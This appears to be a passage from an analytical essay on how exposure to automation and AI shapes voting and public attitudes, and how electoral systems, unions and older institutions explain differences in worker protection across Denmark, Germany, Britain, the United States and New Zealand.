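Anelli, Colantone and Stanig compared people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure to industrial robots in 13 western European countries. Support for radical-right parties was 3.5 percentage points higher in the more exposed group, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the three worked. Average support in the sample was about 5 per cent. Exposure also raised support for the radical left, but by less, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical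 right, study finds*.

These votes were rarely demands for protection from automation. Gallego and Kurer note that populist parties campaign against immigration and trade but seldom against automation. They suggest that people find it easier to blame foreigners than software, that politicians encourage them to, and that automation arrives too gradually to cause a visible shock. If they are right, a government could do what these voters ask and still do nothing about automation, the cause of their trouble.

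The voting rule probably affects how this anger influences politics. Under proportional rules, these voters can elect a radical-right party to parliament and perhaps help it into a coalition, while under plurality voting they have more influence inside a large party. Donald Trump did better in areas more exposed to robots in the 2016 American election. Neither kind of influence obviously leads to better unemployment insurance.

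Evidence on what workers at risk of automation want is mixed. In an eight-country survey, people who thought a machine might replace them wanted more spending on unemployment benefits but no more on retraining. Other studies found no link between automation risk and support for redistribution. Economists often recommend retraining, but it is demanding for a 55-year-old machine operator, who may prefer a pension.

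Researchers also disagree about whether protection softens the political reaction. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that protection made little difference. Where spending and labour regulation did have an effect, exposed workers became more likely to vote for both left-wing and right-wing populists. By contrast, The Loop's *How welfare state policies prevent the insecure from voting far right* reports less far-right voting where welfare policies are generous, among groups including the unemployed, pensioners and permanent employees.

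The two findings concern different people, because unemployed people receive benefits while workers who only fear losing their jobs receive nothing yet. *It's the robots, stupid?* (2024), a study of 20 European countries between 2012 and 2018, found that workers at risk from automation tended to vote against their governments. This tendency was weaker among those with permanent contracts or *co-determination* rights, a legal say in how their employer runs the workplace. These protections might reassure workers who fear losing their jobs, but the workers who have them may also differ in other ways, and a permanent contract may itself be a sign that an employer still needs them.

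### What people expect AI to do to jobs

People in three countries with different voting rules had similar expectations about AI and jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among the roughly 3,300 people in the comparison group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 per cent expected it to increase it. Sixty-four per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

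Germans already had far more protection than Americans, so the thermostat model predicts less demand for intervention in Germany. Either Germans want a higher level of protection or the answers reflect general unease more than a judgement of current policy.

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether politicians could gain support by raising the issue. They showed some participants an invented political statement about AI and automation, then asked whether participants would sign a petition. A pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 points but did not make people more willing to sign. Optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about three points. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, and about 3 per cent did. Politicians who raised the subject might therefore win agreement but few active supporters. The pattern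 held in all three countries, so proportional representation did not make job loss a more promising issue for politicians.

*What is Work For?* (2026), a more recent survey of about 2,000 people in each of Denmark, Britain, the United States and India, found larger national differences. Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them, and 82 per cent were satisfied with their jobs. Danish expectations of AI's economic effect were positive by a net 24 points, while British views of its effect on jobs were negative by a net 36. Only 14 per cent of Britons expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary people. The two net figures may come from different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

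Danes' security could explain why they are calm about AI, though satisfied workers might worry less about AI in any country. If security is the reason, strong protection reduces the pressure on a government to add more. A government could then do little about AI and still be close to what its public wants.

In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge combinations of job and price changes caused by AI or by offshoring (moving work abroad). Respondents cared at least as much about price changes as job changes, and they preferred AI to offshoring. A government that cares mainly about shoppers could therefore let AI replace workers if prices fell enough, as Rogowski and Kayser's theory of majoritarian elections would also suggest. Both countries use plurality voting, so the experiment cannot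 show whether voters under other electoral systems would choose differently.

American opinion has begun to divide by party. In an earlier article on the same research, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), Magistro and colleagues describe Democrats as generally optimistic about AI even when it displaces workers, and Republicans as more sceptical when it threatens jobs. Yet Republicans in Congress have been less willing than Democrats to spend on displaced workers.

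The people most exposed to AI may not ask for help. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that western Europeans in highly exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution and of left-wing parties, because they tended to expect AI to raise their pay. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that occupation did not predict support for AI regulation in seven countries. These attitudes could reverse quickly if exposed workers started losing their jobs.

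### Protections that existed before AI

The table compares Denmark and Germany, which have proportional elections, with Britain and the United States on the protection workers have after losing a job for any reason, including AI.

| | Denmark | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in unions | About two thirds | About one in seven | About one in five | One in ten |
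| Legal notice for a salaried worker dismissed after ten years | Six months | Four months | Ten weeks | None under federal law |
| Mass layoffs | Employer must consult workers' representatives | Employer must consult, and usually negotiate compensation where there is a works council | Employer must consult for at least 30 days, or 45 if it plans 100 or more redundancies | Large employers must give 60 days' notice but need not consult |
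| Unemployment insurance | Up to 90% of earlier pay, below a cap, for up to two years | 60 or 67% of net pay, usually for up to a year | A little over £90 a week for up to six months | Set by states, often about half of earlier pay below a cap, for up to 26 weeks in most |

The Danish benefit is less generous than it looks, since the cap leaves many average earners with about half their pay, and only members of an insurance fund qualify. But in 2019 Denmark spent nearly 2 per cent of national income on getting people back into work through retraining, subsidised jobs and help with job searches, compared with about 0.6 per cent in Germany and 0.1 per cent in the United States.

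Germany relies on *works councils*, bodies that employees elect at their workplace. By law, larger employers must discuss fundamentally new working methods with the council before introducing them. If jobs are at stake, the council can usually insist on a *social plan*, which provides severance pay and sometimes retraining. These rules cover AI without mentioning it. But fewer than half of private-sector employees have a works council.

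The four countries line up roughly as Iversen and Soskice would expect, with the two proportional countries protecting workers more. But Britain and the United States also differ from each other, although both use plurality voting. Britain's duty to consult over mass layoffs came from European law in the 1970s, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. The American program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade began in 1962 and stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. It did not cover people who lost jobs to domestic automation.

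### Measures adopted because of AI

The AI-specific measures that governments had adopted by early 2026 were much smaller, and the proportional countries had no clear lead.

Germany acted first, with a 2021 law that requires employers to tell works councils about planned uses of AI in good time and lets a council hire an expert at the employer's expense to assess them. Angela Merkel's coalition of the centre right and centre left passed it before ChatGPT existed. Since 2024 Germany has also paid part of the wages of workers who retrain with their employer because structural change threatens their jobs. The scheme covers jobs threatened by the move away from fossil fuels as well as by digital technology.

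The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, though the EU has postponed this duty along with the other high-risk rules. The duty covers software that selects or manages staff, and it does not protect workers whose jobs the software takes over.

Danish employers must discuss new technology with committees of managers and employees under a long-standing national agreement between unions and employers. But in 2025 Denmark's political parties agreed to cut spending on employment services by about 2.7 billion kroner a year by 2030 and to end the requirement that every municipality run a job centre.

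British ministers promised in January 2026 to help train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, mostly through short courses, and set up a unit to study AI's effect on work. A separate labour law doubled the maximum penalty for employers who fail to consult over mass redundancies, from 90 to 180 days' pay for each worker. That law came from Labour's long alliance with the unions and was not a response to AI. Labour kept much of its manifesto promise to unions but dropped its promise on advanced AI models. Unions are organised, have a direct stake and help to fund the party.

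The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the US Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs and support rapid retraining. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. It had not become law by the November 2026 election. Since March 2025, New York's mass-layoff form has included a box for employers to tick if automation caused the layoffs. No employer ticked it in the first months, which may mean that AI had eliminated few jobs or that no company wanted to report such layoffs.

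New York's experience shows why rules requiring notice of AI-related layoffs are hard to enforce. A firm may cut staff because orders have fallen and then use AI instead of rehiring. German and Danish rules avoid this problem because they protect workers whatever the cause of the layoff.

### Voting rule, unions or older institutions

Many of these protections are older than the voting rules that might explain them. Danish unions and employers reached their founding agreement in 1899, and the state began to subsidise unemployment funds in 1907. Denmark introduced proportional representation only between 1915 and 1920. Britain created compulsory unemployment insurance in 1911 under a majoritarian system.

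Iversen and Soskice (2009), in *Distribution and Redistribution*, trace differences in equality among today's democracies back to the nineteenth century. They argue that countries where employers and workers were already well organised were more likely both to adopt proportional representation and to build generous welfare states. If so, some of the difference between Denmark and the United States that appears to come from the voting rule is due to that earlier history.

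New Zealand's switch to proportional representation did not lead to unemployment insurance linked to earlier pay, which the country still lacked more than 25 years after its first proportional election. In 2022 the Labour government proposed a scheme that would have paid laid-off workers 80 per cent of their earnings for about seven months. The union federation and the main business lobby both supported it. Labour shelved the scheme a year later, when the cost of living became the main concern. It was governing alone at the time, so no coalition partner was responsible for the decision.

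Union strength explains worker protection better in Denmark than in Germany, where a smaller share of workers belong to unions than in Britain. German workers get much of their influence from works councils, whose rights are written into law. Parliament first established the councils in 1920, soon after a revolution and the introduction of proportional elections, and centre-right and centre-left governments have rebuilt or extended them since 1949. The voting rule may still have helped protect the councils. Germany's large parties have usually needed partners to govern, so an employer who wanted to abolish the councils would have had to persuade several parties.

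Coalitions may therefore help workers most clearly by preserving existing protections. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's single-party government abolished the earnings-related part of unemployment benefit in 1982, and no later government restored it. McGann and colleagues found that British opinion was moving left on public spending during those years. Coalitions cut benefits as well. A Danish centre-right government cut the maximum duration of unemployment benefit from four years to two in 2010, and a German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens cut support for the long-term unemployed in 2005. But both countries still tied insurance benefits to earlier pay. This fits Wlezien and Soroka's finding that policy adjusts more slowly under proportional rules.

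The same slowness could become a weakness if AI displaces people faster than earlier technologies did. Danish and German workers would start with better protection, but a British government could expand benefits within months, although for most of the past 40 years British governments have not wanted to.
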